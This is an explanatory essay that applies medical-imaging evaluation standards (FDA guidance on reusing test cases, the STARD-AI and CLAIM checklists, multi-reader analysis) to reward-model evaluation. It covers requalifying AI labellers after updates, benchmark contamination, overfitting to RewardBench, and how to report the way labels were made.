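Even a labelling model from another company can make the same mistakes as the first model, so people should still check a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

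### Requalification after an update

A radiologist's habits usually change slowly, but a company that provides a labelling model over the internet can replace it overnight. The new version may be better on average but grade medical advice more strictly or penalise flattery less. If the company replaces the model halfway through a labelling project, the developer collecting the labels may mistake a change in the labeller for a change in the responses.

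The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raises this problem for medical devices built on another company's model. According to Innolitics, the agency describes retesting a modified device on the capabilities assessed before it went on sale, and asks how companies should handle changes made by the model's developer. Innolitics had suggested rerunning a test every night to detect unannounced changes. A language-model developer could likewise test its labeller every night on a fixed set of adjudicated pairs, and could keep using an older version of the labeller where the provider allows it.

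Requalifying an updated model is one case where checking disagreements can be enough. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (2023) compares an updated diagnostic model with its predecessor. The researchers adjudicated only 307 of 4,302 episodes and estimated the new version's sensitivity at 99.1% and specificity at 87.5%, compared with 99.1% and 88.9% in a separate validation.

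The shortcut works if the developer already has a sound estimate of the old version's accuracy. Suppose an AI labeller was right on 85% of 1,000 pairs, and its updated version gives a different answer on 100 of them. Experts check those 100 and find that the new version is right on 60 and the old one on 40. The new version therefore has 20 more correct answers, so its accuracy is 87%. This calculation still counts the mistakes that both versions make, because the original 85% accounts for them.

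If nobody measured the old version of the labeller properly, the cases where the old and new versions disagree show only which version is better. The earlier estimate also stops applying when the labeller is used on different material. A language model in training keeps producing new kinds of responses, so a developer may need to requalify the labeller even when it has not changed. To requalify it, the developer needs experts to judge a random sample of the new responses, including pairs on which both versions agree.

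## Protecting the evaluation set and reporting how labels were made

A developer who has paid experts to adjudicate 2,000 pairs will want to reuse those pairs, perhaps to test every new reward model or to check an AI labeller each night. Repeated use gradually makes an evaluation set less reliable, because developers keep the changes that raise the score, and some of those changes help only on that set. Imaging companies face the same temptation, and the FDA's 2022 guidance recommends controls against it.

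### Reusing test cases

The FDA discourages companies from reusing old test cases to evaluate a new or retrained program. But it recognises that cases are hard to acquire, so it allows reuse if a company can show that this doesn't unreasonably bias the results. The controls it recommends, which aren't binding, have fairly close counterparts for a reward model.

| FDA control | Counterpart for a reward-model evaluation set |
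|---|---|
| A firewall: developers see summary results but never the cases | The people training the reward model see its overall score but not the pairs or labels |
| A log of who used the data, under what conditions and with what result | The log includes every scoring run, even those the developer doesn't publish |
| A small fixed limit on how often a company uses each case | A pair leaves the set after, say, three tests |
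| Random selection from a larger database that grows over time | Each test draws pairs from a bank that annotators keep adding to |
| Retirement of cases from outdated equipment | Pairs leave when their responses no longer resemble what current models write |
| New readers for each study | New annotators judge the chatbot each time |

The limit on reuse matters even behind a firewall, because a developer can tune a model to a test using only the overall score. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a reward model on the same 500 pairs, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best version will score about 83% on average by luck, but its expected score on new pairs is still 80%. Real versions share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but a developer may try far more than 20.

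*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of Skywork-Reward-V2, compared eight training formulas by their scores on the public test RewardBench. The standard Bradley–Terry formula scored highest, at 93.8%, but four others came within half a point. A log would show readers how many versions had been tested, though it would not prevent this sort of selection.

The limit also forces developers to ration their tests. With a bank of 10,000 pairs, 2,000 pairs per test and three uses per pair, a developer gets at most 15 tests. It would make sense to save them for important decisions and use cheaper pairs for daily work.

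The rule about new readers applies least well to language models. It excludes clinicians who know the results of an earlier study, but scoring a reward model against fixed labels involves no readers. An AI judge retains nothing from an earlier study, although a later version may have been trained on the published cases.

When a company does reuse cases, the FDA recommends that it report performance separately on the reused cases and on those it has never used. *CoEval* (2026) illustrates the benefit. The researchers trained a very small language model to memorise 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on them, while the stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

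Memorisation caused only part of the 26-point drop. Before this training, the small model scored about ten points higher on the public questions than on the new ones, so the public questions were probably easier. A developer who compares scores on old and new cases therefore also needs scores from a model that has seen neither.

Keeping truthers and readers apart is just as important when both are models. GPT-4 decided which response was better for some of RewardBench's harder chat prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) warns that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. About a tenth of the pairs in the 2024 Skywork dataset had GPT-4 labels, which may have helped Skywork's reward models on those prompts. Anyone who publishes a reward-model test should name the models that set its labels, so that developers can tell when a score partly measures similarity to those models'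 preferences.

### Contamination of public tests

A company can keep a firewall around its own cases, but not around questions and answers that are already on the web. Lambert uses the term "contamination" for evaluation data that ends up in training data. It usually happens when developers scrape websites that host the tests. It can also happen when users type test questions into a chatbot and the developer later trains on their conversations.

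The 2024 Skywork dataset was contaminated less directly. The RewardBench team told Liu and colleagues that some RewardBench prompts seemed to be in the Skywork data. A script that looks for shared runs of words found matches for 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts (23%). It found matches for 800 (27%) in Preference 700K, a dataset used to train several of the top reward models.

The RewardBench team suspects that Llama 3.1 405B, which generated most of the matching prompts, had been trained on them. If so, Liu and colleagues could have trained on the test's questions even if they followed every rule about not looking at the test.

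The contamination doesn't seem to have raised the reward models' scores. Two models retrained without the matching pairs, about 5,000 in all, did slightly better on RewardBench, by 0.5 and 0.6 points. The training data had repeated the test's questions but paired them with new responses written by Llama, so the models had not seen the test's answers.

Leaked answers do more damage. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training a language model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire reasoning benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when it was trained on 15,000 clean examples instead.

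This kind of leak may be present before a developer does any training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some public base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When leaked examples earned no credit, some models' scores fell substantially and the rankings changed. Neither study tested reward-model benchmarks, but developers build reward models from such base models, so the reward models could inherit the problem.

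*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) built its reward-model test from the validation portions of public preference datasets because developers normally leave those out of training. This makes it less likely that a model was trained on the test data, but only if every developer follows the convention, including those who made the base model.

A reward model can also overfit to a test without training on it. Liu and colleagues reached 96.8% on RewardBench after filtering their data further, but they held those models back, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected a better reward model or overfitting. In the same year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. This is consistent with overfitting, although the top models' scores were close enough for small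 differences to have a large effect on the correlation.

RewardBench 2 consists mostly of previously unpublished prompts, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. Overfitting is not the only possible explanation for the drop, because Malik and colleagues also made the questions deliberately harder and increased the number of responses from two to four on most of them. A model that ranks the correct response above a single wrong one 95% of the time would rank it above three wrong ones about 86% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The change in format could therefore account for about nine points. To isolate overfitting, researchers would have to write new questions to the old test's specification.

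### Why 10,000 labels can be worth 600

A clean evaluation set can still make a result look more precise than it is. Device studies usually test several readers on many cases. A company that tested five radiologists on 200 mammograms wants to claim that its program helps radiologists in general with patients in general, but other radiologists or other mammograms would have produced a somewhat different result. Multi-reader, multi-case analysis accounts for this by treating both the readers and the cases as samples, which widens the confidence interval.

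The same reasoning applies to the annotators behind an evaluation set. Suppose a reward model agrees with 70% of 10,000 labels. If the labels were independent, the 95% interval would be 70% plus or minus 0.9 points. But these labels come from only 20 people, and the model matches some people's taste better than others'. In a simple version of the analysis,

variance of the score = V_annotators/A + V_pairs/P + V_rest/L

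where A, P and L are the numbers of annotators, pairs and labels. V_annotators measures how much the model's agreement rate varies from one annotator to another, V_pairs measures how much it varies from pair to pair, and V_rest covers everything else. Assume that the rate has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between annotators and 30 between pairs. The three values are then 0.0064, 0.09 and 0.1136, and the interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side.

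| How the developer collected the labels | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|
| 10,000 labels, wrongly treated as independent | ±0.9 points |
| 20 annotators, 500 different pairs each | ±3.6 |
| 20 annotators, 1,000 different pairs each | ±3.6 |
| 20 annotators, all judging the same 500 pairs | ±4.4 |
| 200 annotators, 50 different pairs each | ±1.4 |

With 20 annotators and 500 different pairs each, the 10,000 labels are about as informative as 620 labels from 620 different people. Doubling the number of labels from the same 20 people barely narrows the interval, while spreading the original 10,000 over 200 people cuts its width by more than half. The standard deviations behind these figures are invented, so a developer would need to estimate them from its own data.

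Having every reader read every case yields the most information per case, which suits hospitals, where cases are scarce. For preference data, where new pairs are easy to produce, the table supports giving annotators different pairs, perhaps with a small shared block to measure agreement.

Whether annotators count as a sample depends on what the developer claims. If 20 employees define the house style and the reward model only has to match those 20, their differences don't make the score less certain, and the interval shrinks back to 0.9 points. If the developer claims the model reflects what the public prefers, the 20 are a small sample.

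Scores on public tests need intervals too. The top model in Malik and colleagues' results, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, scored 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". That part of the test has only 160 questions, so the interval is about 7 points either way. The model's 98.4% on the 495 questions about staying on topic has an interval of about 1 point either way.

The overall score gives six subject areas equal weight, regardless of how many questions each contains, so the smallest areas contribute most of the uncertainty. By this rough calculation, the top model's score of 84.1% should have an interval of about 2 points either way. The runner-up scored 82.1%. The two averages alone don't show that the top model is better, but a question-by-question comparison might, because both models answered the same questions.

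These intervals assume that every label is correct. When people label an evaluation set, a developer can draw both annotators and pairs at random with replacement, recalculate the score, repeat this a thousand times and report the middle 95% of the results. This still doesn't correct for label errors, which limit the score a perfect reward model can get, so the developer should publish its estimate of that limit alongside the interval.

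### What medical researchers should report

Two checklists cover how imaging researchers should describe their labels. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out the minimum that studies of diagnostic AI should report. It has 40 items, including 14 new ones and four revised for AI, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a checklist for a study that follows the guideline. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated the other checklist with a panel of 72 contributors in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*.

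The last column of this table adapts their main requirements to preference labels.

| Subject | What the medical checklists cover | Version for preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | Their number, background and experience | How the developer recruited and tested annotators, or the exact version of an AI labeller |
| Choice of standard | The reasons for it, and its likely errors and biases | Whether a label records a fact, the company's policy or public taste |
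| Instructions | The guidelines and training that annotators received | The full guidelines, with examples |
| Information | Whether labellers saw clinical details or the program's output | Whether annotators saw sources, model names or an AI verdict |
| Disagreement | Variation between and within raters, and how researchers resolved it | Agreement before adjudication, and how many pairs the developer changed or dropped |
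| Precision | Confidence intervals for accuracy | Intervals that allow for both annotators and pairs |

Tejani and colleagues also advise using "reference standard" instead of "ground truth", because "ground truth" suggests that researchers know the absolute truth when the label may be uncertain. This advice applies even more strongly to preferences.

Neither checklist sets a minimum number of graders. A study that relied on one inexperienced grader could comply by disclosing that fact. Researchers can also leave items blank, as they did for sample size, error analysis and data access in one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

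*Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* (2024) presents CLEARR-AI, a checklist for the labels themselves. Elfer and colleagues, who ran the pilot study of pathologists described earlier, adapted it from a quality checklist for pathology to cover any medical images that people interpret.

### What gets reported in practice

Medical researchers often fall well short of these standards. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence for 36 approved programs that analyse eye images and found 167 datasets used to measure diagnostic accuracy.

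| Graders per dataset | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| One | 17% |
| Two | 26% |
| Three or more | 25% |
| Not specified | 32% |

Most studies gave the profession of their graders, but many described the graders' experience only with words such as "trained" or "expert". Some studies with a single grader adjudicated only the cases where the grader and the program disagreed, which makes a program look better than it is. Seven of the 36 programs had no published evidence of their performance.

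These findings provide little evidence about how well the FDA's advice works, since only three of the programs had approval in the United States and 35 in the EU. But they show that a medical product can reach the market without the public being able to find out who set the reference standard.

Researchers in the same field also reuse public data heavily. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models*, reviewed 41 studies of programs that grade diabetic retinopathy, and 37 used public datasets. They rated eight studies at high risk of bias because of the reference standard. Some of these had accepted a public dataset's labels without checking them.

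The documentation for published preference datasets varies in detail. The DICES paper describes the raters in detail, including those who were removed. Liu and colleagues listed who or what labelled each part of the 2024 Skywork data. Based on their figures, a reward model supplied 73% of the preference labels, GPT-4 10% and people 17%.

Even saying that "people" labelled the pairs needs explanation. Nearly half of those human-labelled pairs come from a safety dataset with labels for whether a prompt was harmful and whether a response refused it. Liu and colleagues turned these labels into preferences with a rule that refusals win for harmful prompts and lose for harmless ones, so no annotator had to compare the two responses.

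Malik and colleagues explain how they checked labels in each part of RewardBench 2. They manually verified every example in four of the six parts. For factual accuracy, they kept labels on which two language models agreed and spot-checked some of them. For staying on topic, they checked the method of producing wrong answers instead of each example. The examples in these two parts, which contain 52% of the questions, were therefore not all checked individually by a person. Because they disclosed this, a developer can decide to put more trust in the other four parts.

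*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that companies that sell chatbots generally publish much less. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, only partly addresses this. Providers of general-purpose models must document where their training and test data came from, how they selected and curated it, and how many data points it contains. Regulators can request this documentation, but the public receives only a summary of the training content. The Act's list of what these providers must document does not mention annotators' qualifications, agreement or adjudication, although its separate list for high-risk systems includes labelling procedures. A regulator could reasonably treat labelling as part of curation, but a provider could comply with the wording while disclosing very little about how labels were made.

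### Does documentation improve labels?

The best evidence on checklists is about what researchers report, not whether their labels are right. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) covers 421 studies, which reported a median of 68% of the applicable items in CLAIM's original 2020 version. Compliance was higher after the checklist came out than before, but did not keep rising. At least half the studies left out measures of statistical uncertainty. Over the whole period, researchers became less likely to report how much raters varied or why they had chosen their reference standard.

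Good documentation does not necessarily strengthen a weak reference standard. Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, followed the STARD-AI reporting guideline in a study of 1,051 patients at an Italian hospital, but a single ophthalmologist set the reference standard. They also reported that the program's maker had not disclosed the composition of its training data or how the program combines four photographs into one result.

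Their report does let readers judge the main finding. The program caught all 25 patients known to have disease serious enough to refer, a sensitivity of 100% with a confidence interval from 86% to 100%. The report also discloses that another 15 patients whom the program had passed lacked a complete report from the ophthalmologist. If two of those had serious disease, sensitivity would be 93%, and if all 15 did, it would be 63%.

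Documentation can lead to better labels when somebody acts on it. Liu and colleagues had published the Skywork dataset, so the RewardBench team could find the overlap, and Liu and colleagues then released a cleaned version. Having to write down a procedure may also make a team notice that it has no rule for some cases, such as ties. A developer could test whether documentation improves labels by having two teams label the same pairs, telling only one that it must publish its instructions and agreement rates, and asking independent experts to check both sets of labels.

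Publishing an evaluation set while it is still in use risks contaminating it. A developer could publish its procedures and agreement rates immediately, and release the pairs, votes and adjudicators' reasons when it retires the pairs. Outsiders could then check the labels behind past scores, and any contamination from the release would affect only pairs the developer no longer used.
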